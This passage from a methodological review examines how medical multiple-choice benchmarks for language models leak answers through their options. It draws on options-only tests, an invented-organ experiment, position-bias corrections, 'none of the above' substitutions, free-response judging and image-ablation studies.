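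Mantha also trained a model that compares the question with each option, and its best version reached 46.0% accuracy. As a control, Mantha paired each question with another question's options. Accuracy fell to chance, so the model depended on the question and had not simply learned which answers are common.

How often a diagnosis appears should matter less in CUPCase, where 3,562 cases have 3,271 different diagnoses. But case reports are also biased, because doctors seldom write up an ordinary case of scabies. A model that always chose the rarer disease might therefore beat chance on the invented question.

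### A test about an organ that doesn't exist

The most direct evidence that models can answer medical questions without the relevant knowledge comes from *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025), which tested them with exam-style questions about an invented organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in total. The models also translated the questions into French.

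The tested models had no exposure to the textbooks, so they could not have learned the answers, but they still scored 63.8% on average. Two physicians answered 100 of the English questions and each scored 27%, about what guessing would give.

Griot and colleagues then hid parts of the questions from DeepSeek-V3:

| What DeepSeek-V3 saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing useful (random guessing) | 25% |
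| Options only | 46.5% |
| Question and options | 70.1% |

The model could get almost half of its advantage over guessing from the options alone. In its written reasoning, it sometimes chose an answer because it was more specific than the others, and wrote that such answers are often correct in exams. The options it chose were not significantly longer than the rest.

The other half of the advantage appeared only when the model could see the question, even though it had no knowledge of the organ. The model could match words in the question with words in an option, or reason by analogy with real diseases. A benchmark can therefore pass an options-only test and still reward this kind of guessing.

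Some of the effect may be due to how Griot and colleagues made the questions. Two language models invented most of the details. If models tend to make up similar facts about an imaginary gland, they will guess each other's answers, which physicians can't do. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about questions that models write, including LiveClin's, than about questions that doctors write. Case reports also describe real diseases, so a model can use real medical knowledge and has less need for test-taking tricks.

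### Screening the questions against one model

Builders could test a model on the options alone and delete every question it gets right. The best evidence on this approach comes from law, where *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) applied it to 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the four options for each question and answered eight times, with the options in a random order each time. It was right in 38.3% of the attempts, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, while guessing would be expected to do so on about 0.2 questions. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku answered correctly five or more times, plus a handful with too few usable replies, and kept 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, slightly below chance.

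Other models then answered the remaining questions from the options alone. GPT-5.6 was right 51.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, though most of the weaker models stayed near chance. The screening had removed the questions that Haiku could guess, but stronger models found cues that Haiku had missed. Other models could also guess many of the removed questions. On a sample of them, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% when shown only the options.

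Contamination could be another explanation, because the exam and its answers have been online since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost verbatim for 8.6% of the questions, so some of them were probably in its training data. But it was no better at guessing the correct answers to those questions than to the others. Ovcharov did not run this check on GPT-5.6.

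Diagnosis questions may leak less than these legal ones. Each legal option is a statement such as "Perform minor everyday transactions", and a model that knows the law can recognise the one that matches a real rule. A diagnosis such as "Scabies" is neither true nor false on its own, so a model can't recognise it as correct in the same way. Some exam questions have options that reveal even less because they only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". On 1,655 Swiss law questions of this type, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the question. Disease names probably reveal more than these options but less than the full legal statements, and they probably reveal more when they include details such as "right eye".

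Ovcharov also tried replacing the distractors, in one version with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Sonnet's options-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov considers this version as exploitable as the original because a test-taker could do the opposite of what the model suggests, but this overstates the problem. Someone who avoided Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three options would be right 27.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

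In another version, Sonnet wrote new distractors for 113 questions. Its options-only accuracy was 38.1% with its own distractors and 27.4% with the original ones. The sample is too small to be sure of the difference, but Ovcharov advises against letting a model write distractors for a benchmark that will test models of the same family, and this advice is easy to follow. LiveClin and ClinBench both used OpenAI models to write distractors and then tested OpenAI models.

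### The position of the key

Some models tend to choose options in certain positions, which can look like knowledge if the correct answer is often in those positions. On the screened legal questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question text, better than most of the larger models. It chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29% of the questions.

Ovcharov corrects for this by calculating the accuracy that choosing positions by habit would produce on its own. The calculation multiplies how often the model chooses each position by how often the correct answer is there, then adds the four results. This habit accounts for 28.7% in Llama's case, leaving only 0.5 percentage points of its accuracy, and 25.0% in GPT-5.6's, leaving 26.5.

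A second method, which needs no such calculation, is to put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn, as Ovcharov did for 400 questions. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy when the correct answer comes first is the share of questions where it chooses the first position, and the same goes for the other three positions. These four shares add up to 100%, so the model's average accuracy must be 25%, even if it favors some positions over others.

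| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 108.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 142.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 200.9% | 50.2% |

Nova Pro's result is consistent with chance. Sonnet had the strongest position bias of the three models, and its accuracy ranged from 12.2% when the correct answer came first to 65.0% when it came last. Its average was still above the 25% expected by chance, so its choices also depended on the content.

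*CaseScope*, the pathology benchmark, applies the same idea to diagnosis, using microscope images instead of case reports. Each question has ten options and appears ten times, so that every option takes every position once. A model gets credit only if all ten answers are correct. On the 436 teaching cases, the best open model averaged 50.6% accuracy over the ten versions but answered all ten correctly for only 17.9% of the cases. For the best proprietary models, the figures were 78.3% and 61.7%.

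The strict score, which requires a correct answer in all ten versions of a case, nearly eliminates lucky guesses, but it also drops sharply when a model is slightly unsure. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all ten right in about 60% of cases. The average score across versions is the better estimate of accuracy without position effects, and the strict score shows how stable the answers are.

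Rotating the options doesn't remove cues in the options themselves. A model that chooses "Gorlin syndrome" because the other names look odd will choose it in any position. *CaseScope* reduces this risk by taking the key and the distractors from one standardised list of diagnoses. The distractors also include the diseases that pathologists most often confuse with the key, unless an exclusion rule forbids it. When one of these diseases was among the options, it accounted for 26.6% of the open models' wrong answers, compared with 14.7% if errors had been spread evenly, so these distractors attracted errors as intended. No model helped choose the distractors, so the method doesn't put any particular model at a disadvantage.

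### When a distractor is also right

Attempts to make distractors harder can produce a second correct answer. Balepur and colleagues found this in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU with extra distractors written by language models. Ten models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. But the share of questions flagged for having more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%. In one question about how much an atomic number changes, the distractor "does not change" means the same as the correct answer, "zero".

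CUPCase's method can produce the same fault. ICD-10-CM lists Kearns-Sayre syndrome four times, for the right eye, the left eye, both eyes and an unspecified eye. If a patient had that disease, these would probably be the four closest descriptions. The program would discard one and use the other three as distractors, and every option would name the correct disease. The published vasculitis example has a milder version of this problem. Hypocomplementemic urticarial vasculitis is an inflammation of the blood vessels that causes hives, so the option "Urticaria, unspecified", which means hives, is a poor final diagnosis but not a false one.

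Perets and colleagues looked for correct diagnoses among the distractors in 35 random cases. As with the check for leaked names, the full set could still contain almost 300 faulty questions even if a sample of that size had none.

The exclusion groups in *CaseScope* are a more systematic remedy. They cover outdated synonyms as well as current ones, so "haemangiopericytoma" can't be a distractor for solitary fibrous tumour, the newer name for the same tumour. They also prevent a type of tumour from appearing as an option alongside its subtypes, and squamous cell carcinoma of the cervix from appearing alongside the same cancer of the skin.

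Case-report benchmarks most need to copy the rule against pairing diseases that look identical under the stain. This rule would remove linear IgA disease from the invented question unless the vignette included the biopsy. It is also the hardest rule to automate for case reports, because the evidence differs between vignettes, whereas every case in *CaseScope* has the same stain. A specialist would have to read each vignette and mark every option that a reasonable doctor could defend.

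An average score won't reveal that some questions give away the answer and others have a second correct option, because the first fault raises the score, the second lowers it, and the two can cancel out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the cases in a sound set of 100 questions. In a faulty set, 20 questions give away the answer, and the model gets all of them right instead of 12. Another 20 have a second correct option, and the model picks the one marked correct in only 6 of the 12 it can solve. It scores 62%, almost the same as before, although 40 of the questions are faulty.

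## What happens when the options are removed or changed

Researchers can find out how much the options contribute to accuracy by removing or changing them while keeping the question the same. Accuracy usually falls either way, sometimes by 30 percentage points or more. Researchers can use a simple formula to estimate how much of the fall comes from losing lucky guesses. The rest is harder to explain, because a model that can identify the right disease can still fail a free-response question.

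### The correction for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With *k* options, its expected accuracy is *p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Solving for *s* gives the usual correction:

*s* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 70% to 60% on questions with four options, and the 25% expected from random guessing to zero. With ten options, 70% falls only to 67%, because random guesses are right less often.

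The formula works only if a model either identifies the correct diagnosis or guesses at random among all the options, and models often do something in between. A model that can rule out two of the four diagnoses for the invented patient, and then guesses, will be right half the time. Over many such questions, the formula would estimate that it identified 33% of the answers without guessing, although it guessed every time. The formula can also give too low an estimate, because a model that repeatedly picks a tempting distractor might score 20%, which the formula turns into −7%.

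### An early test on older models

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT-MD, a framework for testing how well models diagnose simulated patients through conversation. It also tests the models on ordinary written vignettes, with and without answer options. Of the 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 are exam questions from MedQA and 100 are skin cases from a public question bank. Three dermatologists wrote the other 100 for the study.

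The models tested date from 2023. GPT-4 was right 82.0% of the time with four options and 48.6% of the time without them, a fall of 33.4 percentage points. Correcting for blind guessing among four options lowers the 82.0% to 76.0%, so guessing explains only 6 of those points.

| Model | Four options | Corrected for guessing | No options | Correct with options on cases it couldn't name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
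| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 37.5% | 45% |
| Mistral-v2-7B | 63.7% | 51.6% | 22.2% | 53% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 39.5% | 19.3% | 16.9% | 27% |

The last column is an estimate calculated from the published scores. It assumes that a model always picks the right option when it can name the disease unaided, so all its other correct choices come from cases it couldn't name.

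LLaMA-2-7B did little better than chance on those cases, so blind guessing explains nearly all of its gap. GPT-4 scored 65%, more than the 50% it would get by always ruling out two distractors and guessing between the other two options. Either it often recognised the right diagnosis when it saw the name, or many of its free-response answers were marked too low.

The options mattered even more when the model had little information about the patient. In one version of the test, GPT-4 received only the simulated patient's opening description of the symptoms. It scored 52.0% with options and 13.3% without.

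### Reasons for the rest of the gap

The table shows five other ways a model could answer the question about the invented patient correctly with options and fail it without them.

| Cause | What happens | What the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The model thinks of dermatitis herpetiformis only after reading the name | It can't recall the disease unprompted |
| Elimination | The model can reject the three distractors but wouldn't have thought of the key | It can't recall the disease unprompted |
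| Several valid diagnoses | The model answers "linear IgA disease", which wasn't among the options and which the vignette can't rule out without the biopsy | The question doesn't work without its options |
| Level of detail | The model answers "autoimmune blistering disease" | It may know the exact disease but not how precise to be |
| Judge error | The model answers "Duhring's disease", and the judge marks it wrong | Nothing about the model |

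Johri and colleagues found evidence of the third cause. One of their dermatologists reviewed the 217 skin cases from MedQA and the public question bank and found that some had several possible diagnoses without the answer options. When the researchers excluded these cases, the models' free-response accuracy rose. The review did not cover the other 1,683 MedQA questions, so it is unclear how much of the overall gap comes from ambiguous vignettes.

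One dermatologist scored 86% on the skin cases with options, and another scored 87% without them. Most of these cases must therefore be answerable without options, at least for a specialist. Options might still help specialists, because the comparison would hide a benefit if the dermatologist who worked without them was the better diagnostician.

### What counts as a correct free-response answer

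Free-response scores depend on the judge's grading rules as well as its mistakes. Suppose the correct diagnosis is Hodgkin's lymphoma and the model answers "lymphoma". Johri and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4, to accept a broader answer like this. DiagnosisArena's judge would also classify the answer as a broader category but would give it no credit.

If the answer key is "lymphoma" and the model answers "Hodgkin's lymphoma", the answer is marked wrong under both sets of rules. Johri and colleagues reject the more specific answer because the vignette may not support the extra detail, though they acknowledge this can underestimate a model. They also give zero to any reply that lists several diagnoses.

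The judge agreed with human experts on 93.35% of the answers. The experts had to follow the same grading rules, so this agreement shows that the judge applied the rules correctly, but not whether the rules were fair. If every disagreement was a correct answer that the judge had rejected, and disagreement was as common outside dermatology, GPT-4's free-response score would rise by about 7 points, a quarter of the gap that remains after correcting for guessing.

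### DiagnosisArena with options

Zhu and colleagues also made a four-option version of DiagnosisArena from the same case reports, which they had already filtered for difficulty. With options, o1's accuracy rose from 31.09% to 61.90%. Baichuan-M1, a much weaker model in free response, rose from below 10% to 58.31%. Correcting for guessing lowers the two multiple-choice scores to 49.2% and 44.4%, so guessing explains less than half of each rise.

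With options, o1's lead shrank from more than 21 points to less than 4. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues took the distractors from partly correct diagnoses in the models' own free-response answers, mainly those of o1 and DeepSeek-R1. As a result, o1 often had to reject diagnoses it had proposed for the same patient, while Baichuan-M1 mostly faced other models' mistakes. By the same estimate as in the CRAFT-MD table, o1 chose correctly in 45% of the cases it had failed in free response, and Baichuan-M1 in at least 54%. The cases o1 had failed were probably harder on average, so the distractors may not fully explain the difference.

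Partly correct distractors can also be true of the patient, because a broader name for the correct diagnosis still applies. In the case of Richter's transformation presenting as a penile ulcer, the three distractors are the original leukaemia, the diffuse large B-cell lymphoma it had turned into, and a CD5-positive form of that lymphoma, which fits the biopsy because the abnormal cells carried the CD5 marker.

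A doctor could defend both lymphoma options as descriptions of the ulcer. The correct option is the most complete, but it is also the longest and the only one that mentions the ulcer, so a test-taker could find it by choosing the most detailed option. A free-response answer that names only the lymphoma gets no credit, so some of the rise in accuracy may come from the model seeing in the options how much detail the correct answer contains.

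### Newer models on exam questions

More recent models still lose a lot of accuracy when the options are removed. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 12 models the same 2,576 four-option exam questions with and without options. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the 12, was the judge. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Blind guessing explains about 6 of the 31 points lost, the same as for GPT-4 in CRAFT-MD. The table shows six of the models.

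| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 24 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 29 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 38 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 33 |

Options narrowed the measured gap between larger and smaller models. The study tested one of each from six developers, and the larger model led by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. Options also changed how some models ranked. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, beat GPT-OSS 20B by almost 9 points with options but scored slightly lower than it without them.

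The two MedGemma models had the largest falls of the 12 models, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models depend more on the options. That is plausible, particularly if the training used many multiple-choice questions, but two models from one developer are weak evidence. On MedBullets, one of the three question sets, the smaller MedGemma's fall was only average.

*MediQAl*, a set of French medical questions, gives some further evidence that answer options hide differences in performance. When models answered freely, they scored 7.5 points lower on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions that test understanding. In multiple choice, the gap was only 3.9 points. The comparison is loose because the formats use different questions.

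The 31-point fall probably overstates what the options contribute. Nananukul and Kejriwal deleted the options without rewriting the questions or removing those that can't be answered without them. One MedMCQA question, for example, requires picking the true statement about a particular baby tooth, which is impossible without the statements. Such questions can't explain most of the fall, though, because Nananukul and Kejriwal's models lost 29 points on MedQA, where such questions are rare. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to screen out questions that don't make sense without options, and they kept 1,259 of MedQA's 1,273.

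Some models may also have reasoned less without options. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with options and 530 without, counting both the prompt and the reply. Longer prompts can't explain a difference that large, because Llama 3.1 8B used only about 1,700 tokens per question with options, including the prompt. Shorter reasoning could therefore explain part of Qwen's 37-point fall.

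Judge errors probably matter less. An independent veterinarian reviewed 25 answers the judge had accepted and 25 it had rejected, and agreed with all the rejections. Because the sample is small, up to 11% of the judge's rejections could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level. Correcting that many would raise the average free-response score by 5.5 points, leaving most of the gap.

### A judge that sees the options

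Cocchieri and colleagues got a very different result with similar questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. GPT-5-mini scored about 91% with the standard options and 86% in free response. Llama3-Med42-8B, a small medical model, did better in free response, scoring 72% compared with 65% with the standard options.

The scoring method may be the main reason. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge received the question, the key and the model's answer. The judge in ReMedQA also received the distractors, and it tried to match each free answer to one of the options. Suppose a model answers "autoimmune blistering disease" for the invented patient, and the options are dermatitis herpetiformis, scabies, contact dermatitis and a wrist fracture. Only dermatitis herpetiformis is an autoimmune blistering disease, so a judge with all the options could easily match the answer to the key. A judge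 without the distractors would have to decide whether the broader name is specific enough, and might reject it.

If the judge often matched vague answers to the nearest option, showing it the options restored some of the help that the models lost when the options were removed. ReMedQA reports 95.5% agreement in a manual check of 300 matches, but this doesn't show whether a vague answer deserved credit for its nearest option.

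When an answer matched no option, another model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded it as correct or incorrect. A medical expert reviewed 200 of Gemini's grades and found about 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and the rest wrong. Unmatched answers made up no more than 10% of any dataset, so these errors could change a score by only a point or two.

The two studies also used different models and prompts, and ReMedQA reworded its free-response questions. Running both judges on the same answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

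### The same patient in both formats

Average scores can hide changes in both directions. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 difficult cases from clinical practice rather than published case reports. Most are orthopaedic cases with X-rays or other scans, and many of the questions are about treatment.

Six of the patients appear in both formats with the same images, which gives 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs (38%), the system passed in one format and failed in the other. It passed only in free response in ten of these and only in multiple choice in six, a split that could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.45).

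| Patient's problem | Systems passing with options | Systems passing without options | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn spine in the neck | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 |
| Failed repair of a knee | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 |
| Hip fracture with other illness | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 |
| Several leg injuries | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 |
| Child with deformity on both sides | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
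| **Total** | **8 of 42** | **12 of 42** | **16** |

Neither format was consistently easier. Six of the ten changes in favour of free response came from the patient with the neck problem. Without that case, the count is six to four in favour of multiple choice. Six patients are too few to estimate how often this would happen in general.

Sharma and colleagues explain the changes in two ways. In free response, a system could pass by mentioning every reasonable plan, but with options it had to choose one. CRAFT-MD's rule against multiple diagnoses would remove that advantage. In other cases the options helped. For the patient with several leg injuries, only two systems gave an acceptable free-response answer, but four passed with options. Most of the systems that failed in free response missed a second fracture or didn't make a correct diagnosis.

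The two formats also had different passing criteria. In multiple choice, a system had to pick the right option and support it with a sound reading of the images. In free response, it passed if acting on its answer would have been acceptable care. This difference could make multiple choice look harder than it was.

Some verdicts might have changed even if the format had not. Each system answered each version only once, and the researchers noticed that a system sometimes answered the same case differently on different dates. Testing each format several times would show how much of the 38% is ordinary variation.

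### "None of the other answers"

Researchers can also keep the multiple-choice format and remove only the correct diagnosis. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer for 68 of them. Six models, told to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68 questions.

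| Model | Original question | "None" version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should keep its score. In their view, a drop in score suggests that the model was matching familiar patterns.

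Probability supports the first part of that argument for questions about the most likely diagnosis. Suppose a doctor thinks the invented patient has a 45% chance of dermatitis herpetiformis, 35% of linear IgA disease, 10% of bullous pemphigoid, 5% of scabies and 5% of something else. If "none of the other answers" replaces dermatitis herpetiformis, it has a 50% chance of being right, because it covers both that disease and any diagnosis not listed. It is still the best choice, so the change would not lower a perfect reasoner's expected accuracy.

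An imperfect test-taker now has to think of dermatitis herpetiformis without seeing its name. This makes the altered question partly free-response, so a model that can only recognise the disease when it is listed will do worse, even if it reasoned properly about the diagnoses it could see.

Models may also avoid "none" for reasons unrelated to medicine. ReMedQA includes a version of each question in which "None of the provided options" replaces the correct answer, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from about 91% to 64% on this version. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions and left only the options, GPT-5-mini chose "none" for about 3.5% of the MedQA items, although it was always the correct answer and random guessing would have picked it 25% of the time.

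Bedi and colleagues could have tested for this tendency to avoid "none" by replacing a distractor with it and leaving the correct answer in place, or by giving both versions of the questions to doctors. They report neither test, so their results don't show whether accuracy fell because the models reason poorly or because they avoid the phrase. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops in accuracy, which suggests that more thorough reasoning helps with the altered questions. But the estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

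Of the 100 altered questions, 32 failed the clinician's check. Cocchieri and colleagues kept 99% of MedQA and describe no such check for their "none" version, so some of the fall they measured may come from questions where one of the remaining options is defensible.

### Consistency across seven versions

The "none" question is one of seven versions in ReMedQA. The others are:

- the standard question;
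- the correct option always in position D;
- options without letters;
- Roman numerals instead of letters;
- an instruction to choose the three wrong options;
- free response.

Cocchieri and colleagues combine the results in two measures. ReAcc is the share of questions a model answers correctly in all seven versions. ReCon is the share it answers the same way in all seven, whether or not the answer is right.

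| Model | Average accuracy | ReCon | ReAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 62.8% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 50.7% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same average accuracy, but GPT-OSS is clearly more consistent, a difference that an ordinary accuracy score would not show.

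The low ReAcc scores look worse than they are, because a model can't get more questions right in all seven versions than it gets right in the hardest one. GPT-5-mini scored 64% on the "none" version, which capped its ReAcc at 64%, and its actual ReAcc was only about 6 points lower. MedGemma-4B was right on only about 6% of the "none" questions. ReAcc therefore depends heavily on how a model handles "none", and it is a poor measure of whether Roman numerals or missing letters confuse the model. The separate scores for each version, which Cocchieri and colleagues also report, measure that better.

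### Missing reasoning or a harder task

A fall in accuracy when the options are removed doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason. The model now has to recall possible diseases instead of comparing four given candidates. It could compare candidates carefully and correctly but fail to recall the right one unprompted. This weakness in recall is still serious in a diagnostic tool, since doctors don't get a short list that is certain to include the answer. But developers might treat it differently from faulty reasoning, for example by letting the model search a medical database for candidates.

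The "none" test has the same limitation, because a model that fails it may have reasoned badly, failed to recall the missing diagnosis or avoided an unfamiliar kind of answer. Accuracy falls less for reasoning models, which fits the first explanation, but longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to recall the diagnosis.

Researchers could separate these causes by following up each failed free-response answer. They would first ask specialists who had not seen the key whether the vignette supports the model's answer. If it does, the question is flawed. Otherwise, they would show the model the key and its own wrong answer, in random order and at the same level of detail, and ask it to choose. A model that switches to the key in well over half of cases probably recognises the disease but failed to recall it. One that keeps choosing its first answer either lacks the knowledge or is weighing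 the evidence badly, and its written reasoning may help show which.

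## Dermatology and other cases that depend on an image

Skin cases are difficult for these benchmarks because the diagnosis often depends on what a doctor sees. A written description that replaces the photograph may already contain an expert's interpretation. Even when the photograph is included, a model may answer from the text alone, and an ordinary accuracy score won't show whether it used the image.

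### What a description gives away

The vignette about the invented patient describes small blisters that "stood in groups among scratch marks". A photograph of the same elbow might show mostly scratches and crusts, because dermatitis herpetiformis itches and patients scratch the blisters open. The table shows how much the test-taker must still work out in three versions of this finding.

| Version | What the test-taker still has to do |
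|---|---|
| A photograph of the elbow | Find the few intact blisters, notice that they form groups, and know what this suggests |
| "Small blisters in groups among scratch marks" | Know what this suggests |
| "Herpetiform vesicles on the extensor surfaces" | Recognise a textbook phrase |

"Herpetiform" means grouped like the blisters of herpes, and the word nearly matches half of the disease's name. A dermatologist could use it in good faith before making the diagnosis. But an author who knows the diagnosis has a reason to describe the one intact group of blisters and leave out the scratches around it, and that selection is hindsight leakage.

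A score on written skin cases measures whether a model can diagnose from an expert's description. This skill is of limited use to a patient or a family doctor who can't describe the rash as an expert would. The text can also contain too little information for a confident diagnosis. The dermatologists in CRAFT-MD were unsure about many of the written skin cases and indicated that they would need a picture to be certain.

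### Clues in the pictures

Pictures can leak the answer too. These are some of the ways it could happen with the invented patient:

| Source of the leak | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | "Grouped vesicles before dapsone" | The finding and the treatment |
| Arrow | Points at the only intact group of blisters | Where the expert looked |
| Filename | "DH_elbow.jpg" | The diagnosis |
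| Later photograph | Clear skin after a year without gluten | The response to treatment |
| Extra panel | A microscope image of granular IgA | The biopsy result |

Captions and filenames are easy to delete, but arrows are harder to remove because they are part of the image, and painting over one can leave a visible patch in the same place. Photographs taken after treatment are easy to miss because often only the caption gives the date, so a benchmark builder who deletes the captions first may no longer be able to tell which photographs to remove. A microscope image of a biopsy, like a written biopsy result, is fair evidence only if the question asks for a diagnosis after the biopsy.

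### Testing with and without the image

An ablation test removes part of the input and measures how much the score changes. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), which uses exam questions, has four versions of each question: the options alone, the options with the question text, the options with the image, and everything together. Comparing the versions separates several effects:

- **Everything minus text only** is what the image adds for a model that already has the text.
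- **Everything minus image only** is what the text adds for a model that already has the image.
- **Image only minus options alone** is what a model can get from the image by itself.

*MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical questions with images, reports results for all four versions. The table shows four of its models. The middle two columns are calculated from the reported gains over the options-only score.

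| Model | Options alone | With text | With image | Everything | Added by the image when the text is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 31.4% | 56.6% | 47.9% | 68.0% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28.5% | 45.2% | 33.1% | 49.3% | 4.1 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 18.6% | 43.9% | 32.2% | 48.0% | 4.1 points |
| MedGemma 4B | 25.9% | 36.0% | 30.1% | 38.5% | 2.5 points |

The text raised all four models' scores more than the image did. For Qwen3.5 27B, the text alone added 25.2 points and the image alone added 16.5. Together they added 36.6, less than the sum of 41.7, so some of the information in the text and the image overlapped. The image also helped this model more than the other three, so a small gain from the image can be due to the model as well as the questions.

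### Two experiments with the NEJM Image Challenge

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, tested four models on 200 cases published between August 2021 and May 2025. Dermatology was the largest specialty, with 30 cases. Each model answered from the text and image together, from the text alone and from the image alone.

| Model | Text and image | Text only | Image only |
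|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 94.0% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 92.0% | 89.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 90.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 69.0% | 77.0% | 36.5% |

Without the image, the three best models scored between 1.5 and 3 points lower and Qwen 3 scored higher. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The most surprising score is o4-mini-high's 91.5% from the image alone. The model solved 188 of the 200 cases with both inputs, 185 from the text alone and 183 from the image alone. It must therefore have solved at least 168 cases (185 + 183 − 200) from either input alone. Some NEJM images are so typical of a disease that an expert needs no history, but it would be remarkable if this were true of more than four in five cases.

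Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may have memorised some of the cases, which circulate widely online. They don't report whether it did worse on cases published after its training cut-off. They also used the models through public chat websites, where o4-mini-high could search the web, and they don't report turning search off in their methods. The human participants had to work without references. An attending physician in internal medicine scored 70.5%, and three medical students scored between 38.5% and 47.5%.

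Johri and colleagues had run a similar experiment for CRAFT-MD with GPT-4V, an early model that could read images. They downloaded 100 NEJM cases whose diagnosis depended heavily on the image, but GPT-4V's content filter blocked 26 of them. The remaining 74 may not be typical, since the filter probably blocks images of some parts of the body more often than others.

| Format | With image | Without image | Difference |
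|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 84.2% | 78.7% | 5.5 points |
| Free response | 49.2% | 47.1% | 2.1 points |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 74 cases, a useful gain could easily have gone undetected. If the image changed whether the answer was right in a fifth of the cases, the margin of error on the 5.5-point difference would be about 10 points either way. Removing the answer options lowered GPT-4V's accuracy by 35 points, a much larger effect than the image had, even though these cases were supposed to depend on a picture.

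### Three explanations for a small difference

A model may score almost the same without the image as with it because the text is enough, because the model ignores the image, or because it remembers the case. These explanations predict different results in other tests.

| Explanation | Image without text | A photograph of another disease swapped in | Unpublished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is enough, but the model can read images | Well above the options-only score | Some answers change | Still a small difference |
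| The model ignores the image | Same as the options-only score | No answers change | Still a small difference |
| The model remembers the case | High if it recognises the picture | Few answers change | Accuracy falls |

The image-only scores show that o4-mini-high, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro made some use of the images, unless the options alone made the answers far easier to guess than usual. GPT-4V has no image-only score, so the experiment can't distinguish between the three explanations in its case.

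*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used the swap test on X-rays, replacing an X-ray with one that had the opposite label and counting how often the model's answer flipped. It also tested a model that received no images. That model scored 55.3%, only slightly above the 52.0% that answering "no" to every question would score.

Training may lead models to ignore images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that training on text-only medical questions can improve scores on image questions at least as much as training with images. If so, a model can score higher on an image benchmark without having become better at reading images.

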